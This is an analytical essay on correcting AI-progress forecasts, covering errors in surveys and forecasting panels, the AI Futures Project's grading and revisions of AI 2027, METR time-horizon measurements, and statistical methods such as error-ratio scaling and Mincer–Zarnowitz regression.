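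Some of the error arose because forecasters didn't know what AI could already do. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned yearly forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores from another platform, Hypermind, starting in 2021. Its forecasters expected a MATH score of 12.7 percent by mid-2022, but the actual score was 50.3 percent. A model called Minerva achieved it, and its results appeared just as the tournament's participants were entering their first forecasts. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the superforecasters at first gave only a 5 percent chance of a score above 55 percent by 2024, although Minerva had just scored 50.3. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. Steinhardt suspects that the experts' first forecasts were better partly because they had already heard about Minerva.

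Steinhardt, the Metaculus crowd and the Hypermind forecasters all forecast mid-2023 scores on MATH and MMLU, using nearly the same public information. Steinhardt's forecast, made in July 2022 when he already knew Minerva's score, slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU, but both results were well inside his expected range. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. On Hypermind, the MMLU result fell far outside the forecast distribution for the second year in a row.

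The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate change in every field. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

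Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts did better, but did not clearly beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks, including those from AI. On average, the more accurate forecasters held about the same long-run views as everyone else, so we can't use their accuracy in this tournament to decide which long-run views to trust.

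### A forecast revised after seven weeks

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had finished third in the AI Digest survey, published forecasts for the year. One was about the time horizon measured by METR, an AI testing organisation where Cotra now works. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a human expert needs for software tasks that the model completes about half the time.

At the time, the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend gave somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for a possible recent speed-up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

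In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. By early March Cotra had abandoned the forecast and guessed that AI time horizons would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure them (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

No model had reached 24 hours by then. On a logarithmic scale, 12 hours is 56 percent of the way from five to 24, so more than half of the growth Cotra expected by the end of the year had apparently happened by February. But METR's suite contained few tasks long enough to test such a model, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's result ran from 5.3 hours to 66, or from 4 to 164 percent of the expected growth. Cotra also relied on the model's results on the suite's 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, 14 of which it solved at least some of the time.

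METR has since updated its measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

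If a working week means 40 hours, the November figure is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. Six more weeks of growth at that doubling rate would raise it to about 52 hours, roughly twice the January median and half the March guess. The comparison is loose because METR added longer tasks in between. It still suggests that Cotra was right to raise the forecast but may have raised it too far in response to one very noisy measurement.

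### Who was too slow in 2025 and 2026

Todd compares several groups' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026, and concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, that experts underestimated it somewhat less, and that Todd had underestimated it as well. In Todd's assessment, only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd judges informally whether each forecast was too slow or on track, and does not calculate an overall score.

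Many of the forecasts come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that Todd joined in August 2025. Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected, and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was already about 40 percent by the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent in September 2026. AI therefore passed 32 percent within five months, instead of the roughly 16 Todd had expected, for a time ratio of at most about 0.3.

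The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, were no more accurate. Todd's forecast of 23 percent by the end of 2026 was again well above average, but the best score had already reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports, however, that a quarter of the superforecasters on the panel predicted at least 60 percent on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

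Forecasters misjudged revenue and workplace use as well as test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

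The largest miss was in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the actual wait was under two years against a forecast of about 29, a time ratio of about 0.06. Applying that ratio to the example forecast would move the median AGI date from ten years away to about seven months away. One question is too little evidence for such a large adjustment, especially when it was chosen because the answer was so surprising. Todd's own estimate of a 7 percent chance by December 2027 was better than the survey's forecast, though Todd still called it "woefully off".

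The timing of Todd's October review also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. Most of the panel expected models to reach a horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, under a stricter version of METR's measure that requires success 80 percent of the time. Models passed three hours in April, which showed that the forecast was too low. A forecast that is too high can't be shown to be wrong until December. Todd's median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out to be too high, but it still counted as within range at the time. Of Todd's five panel forecasts, three were inside the stated interval, and the two clear misses both underestimated progress.

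### What the sign of the error depends on

Periods, subjects and forecasters all differ between these records, so comparing one record with another can't separate their effects. Narrower comparisons are more informative.

A single set of forecasts can overestimate progress in some areas and underestimate it in others. According to the AI Futures Project, progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027* during 2025, and preliminary data up to July 2026 suggest about 75 percent. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, putting it at $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd points out that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

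The 2025 result on FrontierMath was about 40 percent. A small Metaculus crowd had a median forecast of 65.7 percent for the end of 2025, while the AI Digest respondents forecast 40 percent. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected less than 32 percent by the end of 2026. A correction estimated from this one benchmark would therefore shift the first group's forecasts toward slower progress, leave the second group's unchanged and shift the third group's toward faster progress. An error measured on superforecasters is little help in correcting a forecast by the *AI 2027* team.

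The effect of the period is the hardest to isolate. Forecasts on Dillon's yes/no questions from before mid-2021 tended to expect too much progress, and those in most of the later records expected too little, but the later questions are also much more about benchmarks and revenue. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded in 2023 that researchers surveyed in 2016 had predicted the pace of progress about right. Cotra's forecasts allow a comparison within one person. Those for 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, but the time-horizon forecast for 2026 looked too pessimistic within weeks. A correction based on the 2025 benchmark errors would have lowered the 2026 forecast and made it worse.

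The scored forecasts support widening forecasts more consistently than shifting them. Outcomes landed far from the median on both sides in Dillon's numeric questions, and the optimistic misses in Prieto's tournament were mostly large. The bias also changes sign between periods, and a forecaster who can't tell which way the next error will go has to treat it as uncertainty. The main exception is yes/no questions, where forecasters were if anything too cautious. To justify moving an AGI date earlier, a forecaster would need a record from similar people, on similar questions, in a period that resembles the one ahead.

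## Scaling the remaining time by an error ratio

The simplest correction assumes that a forecaster who has misjudged the speed of AI progress will keep misjudging it by the same proportion. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each resolved forecast, compute the time ratio. If only a pace multiplier is available, divide 1 by it.
2. Average the natural logarithms of the time ratios, then convert the average back into a single ratio, R.
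3. Multiply every percentile of the open forecast's waiting time by R.

In the 2025 AI Digest survey, the benchmark and revenue questions had a geometric mean pace multiplier of 1.20, so R is 0.83. Scaling the example forecast by R moves the median from 10 years to 8.3, the 10th percentile from 2.8 years to 2.3 and the 90th from 36 to 30. The log standard deviation stays at 1, so scaling doesn't correct overconfidence. Todd's informal rule for AI company leaders does widen the forecast somewhat, because it uses a range of ratios from 1 to 3 instead of a single ratio.

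Averaging logarithms gives the same answer whether we start from time ratios or from pace multipliers, but taking an arithmetic mean does not. The arithmetic mean of the survey's six multipliers is 1.245, which implies an R of 0.80, while the arithmetic mean of the six time ratios is 0.86. The ten-year median would become 8.0 or 8.6 years, depending only on which of the two we averaged. The drawback of logarithms is that one tiny multiplier can dominate the average, and a multiplier of zero, from a quantity that didn't move at all, makes the average useless. A median is less affected by such cases but doesn't reflect how large the extreme errors were.

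### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has applied this method to its own scenario. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might develop from April 2025 to the end of 2027 and gives numbers for many of the steps. In February 2026 the group compared 15 of those numbers with what had happened and estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the "takeoff" from full automation of coding to superintelligence happens during 2027. The group calculated that at 65 percent of the pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

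We can check this with the dates in the scenario's supplementary material. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) puts the superhuman coder, an AI that does the best engineers' coding work faster and cheaply, in March 2027 and superintelligence in December 2027. These dates are 23 and 32 months after the April 2025 start. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 35 and 49 months, which moves the superhuman coder to March 2028 and superintelligence to May 2029.

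The calculated end date matches the published one, but the calculated start is a few months later than the published "late 2027". If the original takeoff starts in January 2027, the calculation is 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, which moves the start to December 2027 and matches the published date. The group probably used January, because it described the takeoff as happening over the course of 2027. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used the same 65 percent and put automated coding in 2028, which fits the March milestone better.

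The wait must be counted from the date of the forecast. In February 2026 the superhuman coder was 13 months away on the scenario's calendar, and dividing 13 by 0.65 gives 20 months, or October 2027. That is five months earlier than the full calculation gives, because it leaves out the delay that had already built up. Ten months had passed since the forecast, but at 65 percent of the predicted pace, AI had made only 6.5 months of the scenario's progress. Counting from today is correct only for a forecast made today, because its author already knows how far AI has come.

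### What goes into the average

The 65 percent is an average over categories of prediction, such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The difference comes largely from computing power, which accounted for seven of the 15 predictions and mostly grew on schedule. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight averaged about 53 percent.

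The next table shows how much the choice matters. The dates are new calculations from the April 2025 start and the two milestones above.

| Pace relative to the scenario | Where the figure comes from | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The scenario itself | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | July 2027 | June 2028 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions | November 2027 | November 2028 |
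| 65% | Main February estimate | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 58% | Lowest of the category averages | August 2028 | November 2029 |

The AI Futures Project preferred categories because most of its uncertainty concerns what AI can do with a given amount of compute, and counting compute seven times provides little information about that. This is reasonable, but it gives a category that rests on one unreliable number as much weight as a category with seven numbers.

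One such number was "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. Nobody can observe it directly, and its score was only 17 percent. One of the scenario's authors explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because the group had since lowered its estimate of what uplift had been at the start, in April 2025. It did so after a METR trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its old one for early 2025. Uplift may well have grown during the year, but measured from the old starting level, it had barely moved.

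Even a directly measured quantity can produce two error ratios, depending on which version of the forecast it is compared with. METR's stricter, 80 percent time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained a graphing error. The first comparison tests the model, and the second tests what readers saw. The forecasters could defend using either ratio, though the first would slightly shorten the remaining time and the second would lengthen it.

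The 65 percent figure is a fair correction to the scenario's dates, but Kokotajlo and colleagues can't simply apply it to their own medians. They chose 2027 for the scenario because it was their single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. Any forecast with a long tail of late dates has this gap. In the example forecast, the most likely moment for AGI to arrive is 3.7 years away, but the median is 10. If AGI arrived exactly at the median, a scenario built around the most likely date would have a pace of 37 percent. Correcting the median by that pace would turn a perfect forecast of 10 years into one of 27.

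The group also adjusted the result for slowdowns it expected in the growth of training compute and the research workforce. It first tuned its computer model so that the takeoff happened on the rescaled dates without any slowdown, then added the slowdowns. The takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, about half a year later at the start and a year later at the end. Unlike scaling alone, this adjustment includes a reason for the future pace to differ from the past one. The size of the adjustment depends on the model, which leaves out AI's effect on hardware research. Including that effect would shorten the takeoff.

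### The August revision

By August 2026 the estimate had risen, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace of progress at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the metrics and how they were averaged. If progress continued at 75 percent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028. The Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, which is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder.

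These dates fit the formula if the scenario reaches the Automated Coder around December 2026, 20 months after the start. Dividing those 20 months by 0.75 and 0.6 moves the milestone to July 2027 and January 2028. At 65 percent it would come in November 2027, but the April update said 2028, so the group may have changed the scenario date it was counting to. Such a change alone can make two rescaled dates differ by a few months.

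Part of the rise from 65 percent came from changes to the list of predictions. The group dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and its late-2025 compute predictions, and it split uplift into separate public and internal figures. One of the dropped benchmark predictions was that the best SWE-Bench Verified score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The score reached 74.5 percent, which gave a pace multiplier of 0.19. Removing that prediction raises the average, while removing compute predictions that were on schedule lowers it.

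The worst remaining error was on public concern about AI, measured by a survey that showed no increase. In discussing the update, the group accepted that it perhaps should have left this category out, since attention to AI isn't progress in AI. Leaving it out would have produced earlier dates. The reason is good, but the group reached it only after seeing the result. Choosing the metrics in advance would leave less room for such decisions.

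### When the pace changes

A single ratio assumes that the pace, relative to the forecast, stays constant. If it varies, the milestone arrives when the scenario time covered adds up to the forecast wait:

(pace in month 1) + (pace in month 2) + … = forecast wait in months

With a constant pace, this reduces to dividing the wait by the pace. When the pace is rising, the average since the start understates the current pace. Suppose the February and August 2026 estimates had used the same predictions. A pace of 65 percent means that 6.5 months of the scenario had happened by February, and 75 percent means that 12 months had happened by August. The recent pace would then be 5.5 scenario months in six calendar months, or about 90 percent. If that pace continues from August, the superhuman coder arrives in August 2027, compared with November 2027 at the average pace of 75 percent.

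In November 2026 the same group published a much larger revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It was prompted by METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The group converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Even with the settings of its most aggressive forecaster, the group's August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

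In November 2026, reality was five months ahead, level with April 2027 in the scenario. It had covered 24 scenario months in the 19 months since April 2025, a pace of about 126 percent. At a constant 75 percent, it would have reached only June 2026 in the scenario, ten months earlier. The scenario places the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in August 2027. That milestone would arrive in May 2028 at a pace of 75 percent and in February 2027 at 126 percent.

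By coincidence, the group's full model also gives a median of February 2027 when limited to simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The group's simpler extrapolations mostly give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. These forecasts rely on the recent rate of change and on AI speeding up its own development, so they barely depend on the earlier 65 or 75 percent figure.

The 1.26 figure measures one thing at one company, so simply substituting it for 0.75 would be a mistake. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measurement, based on a combined index of benchmarks, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders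 can't check the judgement that AI is the main cause. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend, though Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at publicly released models could still see that pattern.

The main disagreement is over how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' labour would have to speed up to explain the doubling. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by roughly the square of that factor. Cotra rounds the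 factor to between 2 and 3, which gives 4 to 9, and then raises the estimate to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 in informal polls.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such figures implausible. Tadepalli calculates that a company whose researchers worked seven times faster with AI would rather fire 98 percent of them than give up its AI models. When OpenAI researchers answered a similar question about going back to an older model, their median answer was 40 percent of headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies labour is only 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger, but thinks extra compute for experiments explains about as much of the acceleration as AI labour does.

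The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. On Cotra's assumptions about how software research contributes to the overall pace, that would raise the pace to between 1.45 and 1.6 times its old level. The two views fall on opposite sides of this range, since an overall speed-up of 1.7 is ahead of schedule and one of 1.1 is far behind. The pace multiplier for this indicator could therefore be above or below 1, depending on evidence that Anthropic has mostly withheld.

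Constant scaling has a further weakness because the scenario accelerates. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that superhuman coders would make algorithmic progress five times as fast as humans alone, and superhuman AI researchers 25 times. Dividing by 0.65 stretches the takeoff, the time from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, from nine months to 14. Slow benchmark progress in 2025 is some evidence that the takeoff will start late, but much weaker evidence of how long it will last. If the takeoff started in March 2028 and ran at the scenario's original speed, it would end in December 2028, instead of May 2029 with the 14-month takeoff.

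### A test on the 2016 expert survey

We can't yet use the grading of *AI 2027* to test whether scaling improves forecasts, because the milestones whose dates were scaled haven't resolved. Rethink Priorities ran a small test on forecasts that had partly resolved. These came from 2016, when machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing good Python code. For each task, they gave the number of years until AI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of success.

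In February 2023, Rethink Priorities judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks, while the researchers' forecasts implied about nine. The survey had counted a task as feasible if a well-funded lab could do it within a year of trying, so Rethink Priorities compared the tasks achieved after 6.5 years with the forecasts for 5.5 years. It then tested how the median forecasts would have scored if every predicted wait had been longer or shorter.

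Its scoring rounded each probability, so a task with a 10 percent chance at three years and a 50 percent chance at ten counted as 10 percent at 5.5 years, although the true forecast lay somewhere between 10 and 50 percent. The published forecasts and outcomes allow a recalculation. In the following table, the third column reapplies the stated rounding rule, and the last column instead interpolates linearly between the forecast points.

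| Change to every wait | Published Brier score | Recalculated with rounding | Recalculated without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| None | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On the published scores, any scaling made the forecasts worse. The recalculated score for the unscaled forecasts matches the published one, but the penalties for scaling are smaller, and without rounding, the penalty for scaling by a factor of 1.2 in either direction almost disappears. The test is therefore mild evidence against corrections by a factor as large as 1.5, and it can't detect a bias of 20 percent.

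Rounding matters so much because 13 of the 32 tasks had a 10 percent chance at five years and a 50 percent chance at ten. The rule treats all 13 as 10 percent in every row of the table, so scaling can't improve their scores. Shortening the waits by a factor of 1.5 would have given each a chance of about 36 percent, which is closer than 10 percent to the share that had happened, 4 of 13. Other tasks, mostly in games and robotics, were slower than forecast and move the total score in the opposite direction.

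The outcomes were also partly matters of opinion. After a commenter objected, Rethink Priorities changed its verdict on two tasks, playing the game StarCraft and explaining moves in games, which raised the unscaled score from 0.19 to 0.21. Scaling every wait by 1.2 changes the recalculated score by about as much. Getting the order of the tasks wrong worsened the score more, since shuffling the forecasts at random among them gave 0.31.

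The review is now mainly of historical interest. It took place three months after ChatGPT's release, when AI had still not done 22 of the tasks. The researchers' median wait for AI to win the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, was 35 years. AI reached gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad within nine years, which makes 35 look far too long. The conclusion that no correction was needed also soon proved wrong. A commenter on the review noted that experts in a 2022 version of the survey had put several milestones about five years away, and ChatGPT reached some of them within months.

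### Repairing the input that was wrong

Scaling treats a forecast as a single number that was too high or too low. When the forecast comes from a model, a forecaster may be able to find the wrong input, replace it and run the model again. The new forecast can differ a good deal from the scaled one.

The AI Futures Project revised its uplift estimate, and its August update includes a simple formula in which the speed-up from AI coding tools, minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. If the current speed-up is really only 1.5, the quantity starts at 0.5 and needs one more doubling. That delays the milestone by five months, and the delay would be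 the same if the milestone were ten years away. Scaling the remaining time would wrongly make this delay grow with the wait. Scaling is appropriate for a mistake about the doubling time, because the delay it causes does grow with the wait.

Bio Anchors, Cotra's 2020 model, offers a larger example. It divided the compute needed for transformative AI by the growth in "effective compute", which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Algorithmic efficiency, which tripled each year instead of improving by the projected 30 percent, accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

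Cotra based the weak input mostly on Hernandez and Brown's measurements of the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system, which halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard, current tasks than on old ones where researchers have already found the easy gains. Cotra had said that this input had received the least attention of any part of the model, and the blogger Nostalgebraist pointed to it as a weakness at the time.

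We can compare the two corrections on a later version of the model. Tom Davidson's 2023 update kept much the same growth assumptions but added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, and its median was 2043. The logarithm of effective compute actually grew 1.85 times as fast as assumed, so R is 0.54. Scaling the 20-year wait from 2023 by R gives about 2034. When John Crox put newer estimates of the inputs into Davidson's model in 2025, the model gave 2030. Updating the inputs probably moves the date further because faster growth also brings forward the point at which AI starts to speed up research, which a constant ratio can't capture.

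Nobody knows yet which date is closer. The repaired model still assumes that the growth rates measured between 2020 and 2025 and companies' spending plans are a good guide to the following years. But a critic can examine each of those rates separately, which isn't possible with a single ratio of 0.54, and can argue, for instance, that spending on compute must slow down but algorithmic progress doesn't have to.

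Repairing a forecast also requires knowing which input was wrong, and in this case five years of new data made that much clearer. In 2020, Cotra's own uncertainty analysis gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. Most AGI forecasts are even harder to repair, because survey respondents and forecasting crowds give only a date or a distribution, so a correction can only scale that answer.

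## Regressing outcomes on forecasts

Scaling applies the same ratio to every forecast, whether the predicted wait is one year or thirty, but forecasters' errors may vary with the length of the wait. Someone could date next year's benchmark results almost perfectly and still expect distant milestones to take twice as long as they do. We can detect such a pattern by fitting a line to past pairs of forecasts and outcomes, then use the line to correct new forecasts.

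### The Mincer–Zarnowitz line

Economists call this a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, applied it to business forecasts of the US economy:

outcome = a + b × forecast + error

Regressing outcomes on forecasts gives the line a + b × forecast. If a = 0 and b = 1, outcomes equal forecasts on average at every forecast level, and the forecasts need no correction. Mincer and Zarnowitz tested the two conditions jointly. If the test rejects them, a + b × forecast is the corrected forecast.

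The correction is a shift followed by a rotation. If a forecaster has repeatedly guessed too low, the shift raises every forecast by the average past error. If high forecasts also tend to be too high and low ones too low, the regression of outcomes on forecasts has a slope below 1, and the rotation pulls each forecast towards the average. The mean squared error is the sum of a part due to the average error, a part due to the slope, and a remainder that no linear correction can remove.

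One set of forecasts of gross national product for 1953 to 1963 had almost no average error. The forecasts averaged $459.9 billion and the outcomes $458.1 billion. But the slope was 0.925 instead of 1, and that difference accounted for 55 percent of the mean squared error, while the average error accounted for 5 percent. Applying the fitted line would have cut the root mean squared error from $7.9 billion to about $5.1 billion. This overstates the benefit of the correction, because the same eleven years are used to fit the line and to test it.

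Mincer and Zarnowitz treated the forecast as the predictor because it is available first. Swapping the two variables gives a different line. If b = 1 and forecasts explain half of the variation in outcomes, a regression of forecasts on outcomes has a slope of 0.5. Events that came unusually early will then seem, on average, to have been forecast too late, even though the forecasts need no correction. Anyone who starts from a startling AI result and asks how badly forecasters missed it is likewise reasoning from outcome to forecast.

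The slope also depends on which quantity is regressed. When Mincer and Zarnowitz used the level of each economic series, most slopes were close to 1 because forecasts and outcomes followed the same upward trend. For year-to-year changes, most slopes were much lower. In one set of consumption forecasts, the slope fell from 0.94 to 0.53. A regression of arrival years on forecast years would have the same flaw if it pooled AI predictions made over several decades, since a prediction made in 2025 can't be for a date before 2025. Using waiting times, counted from the day of each forecast, avoids this problem.

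### Waiting times on a logarithmic scale

For timeline forecasts, the regression becomes:

ln(actual wait) = a + b × ln(forecast wait) + error

Converting back from logarithms gives the corrected wait and the time ratio it implies:

corrected wait = e^a × (forecast wait)^b

time ratio = e^a × (forecast wait)^(b − 1)

When b = 1, the forecast wait drops out of the second formula, so every forecast has the same time ratio, e^a. If we fix b at 1 and fit only a, the best value of a is the average log error, and e^a is the ratio R used in scaling. Scaling is therefore a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression with the slope assumed to be 1 instead of estimated.

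A slope below 1 means that the ratio of actual to forecast wait falls as the forecast wait gets longer, and a slope above 1 means that it rises. If we measure waits in years, the intercept is the log error of a one-year forecast, so its value depends on the unit and means little without the slope.

In the next table, past forecasts had a geometric mean of three years, and the milestones took 0.7 times as long. The three slopes are invented.

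| Slope b | Forecast of 1 year becomes | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 years | 2.1 years | 5.5 years | 13 years |
| 1 (scaling) | 0.7 years | 2.1 years | 7.0 years | 21 years |
| 1.2 | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 8.9 years | 33 years |

The three lines give the same result for three-year forecasts, where the data are, and diverge elsewhere. For the 30-year forecast, the slope determines whether the correction moves the date earlier or later.

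The regression line should correct only the median. Applying it to every percentile, as scaling does, would multiply the log standard deviation by the slope, b. With a slope of 0.8, this would narrow the forecast without any evidence that it was too wide.

The scored AI records contain little information about b. The AI Digest questions were all about the end of 2025, so their horizons were all about a year and we can't estimate a slope over horizons. We could instead regress the actual rise in each score on the forecast rise. For the survey's four percentage benchmarks, this gives a slope of −0.42, with a 90 percent interval from −4.8 to 4.0, which is too wide to be informative. Date questions vary in horizon, but fitting only those that have resolved biases the slope, because a long-horizon forecast can have resolved by now only if the event came early.

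### The error of a corrected forecast

A corrected forecast is uncertain because outcomes scatter around the line and because we know neither the line's height nor its slope exactly. Let x be the logarithm of a forecast wait, x̄ its average over the n past questions, and x₀ its value in the new forecast. Let s be the standard deviation of the scatter, and let Sxx be the sum of the squared distances of the past x values from x̄.

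- The scatter of a single outcome has variance s².
- The height of the line at x̄ is an average over n questions, so its variance is s²/n.
- The slope has variance s²/Sxx. An error in the slope grows in proportion to the distance from x̄, so it adds (x₀ − x̄)² × s²/Sxx.

Under the usual regression assumptions the three errors are independent and their variances add up. The square root of the total is the prediction error:

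prediction error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster has ten resolved date questions with a mean horizon of 3 years, Sxx = 3 and s = 0.6. For a new three-year forecast the last term is zero, so the prediction error is 0.6 × √1.1, or 0.63. A 90 percent interval extends 1.86 prediction errors each way. The multiplier would be 1.64 if we knew s, but we have to estimate it from only ten questions, so we use the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Since 0.63 × 1.86 is 1.17 and e^1.17 is 3.2, the interval runs from the corrected median divided by 3.2 to 3.2 times the corrected median.

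For a ten-year forecast, x₀ − x̄ is ln(10 ÷ 3), or 1.20. Its square divided by Sxx is 0.48, which raises the prediction error to 0.755, so the interval extends by a factor of 4.1 above and below the median. If the fitted slope is 1 and the typical time ratio is 0.7, the corrected median is 7 years and the interval runs from 1.7 to 28 years.

Much of that range comes from uncertainty in the slope. The slope's standard error is 0.6 ÷ √3, or 0.35, so its 90 percent interval runs from 0.36 to 1.64. Slopes at those two ends would give corrected medians of 3.2 and 15 years, respectively. Scaling leaves out this uncertainty because it treats the slope as known, so it would give a factor of about 3.2 at every horizon.

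Even 4.1 is less than the factor of 5.2 in the example forecast's own 90 percent range, so a forecaster who adopted the regression's interval would become more confident about AGI because of ten near-term questions. The formula doesn't justify that confidence, because it assumes the straight line holds. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a statistics course text, limits the formula to new values within the range of the data and requires a linear relationship and independent, normally distributed errors of equal spread. In the invented record, horizons within one standard deviation of the mean run from 1.7 to 5.3 years, so a ten-year horizon is probably longer than any in the record.

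The data from the ten past questions would not show a bend in the line beyond that range. Suppose the slope is 1 up to five years and 0.5 after that, because AI speeds up its own development and shortens the later part of long waits. The corrected median for a ten-year forecast is then about 5 years. If obstacles accumulate instead and the slope beyond five years is 1.5, the corrected median is about 10 years.

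### Noise in the recorded forecasts

A recorded forecast is an imperfect measure of what forecasters believe. The median of a ten-person crowd depends on who happened to answer, and people asked for a number of years often choose a round one. This noise flattens the regression line, because the longest recorded forecasts tend to be ones it has lengthened and the shortest tend to be ones it has shortened, while the actual waits are unaffected. Random noise in the outcomes makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it.

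Berglund (2012), in *Regression dilution bias*, gives the size of the effect for medical measurements:

observed slope = true slope × reliability ratio

The reliability ratio is the variance of the noise-free values divided by the variance of the recorded ones. In the invented record, the logarithms of the forecast waits have a variance of 0.33. If noise typically changes a recorded forecast by a factor of 1.35, the noise has a variance of 0.09 on the log scale, and the reliability ratio is 0.73. A true slope of 1 would then appear as 0.73 on average, and the corrected median for the ten-year forecast would fall from 7 years to 5.1. The forecaster might conclude that distant milestones come disproportionately early, when noise alone had lowered the slope.

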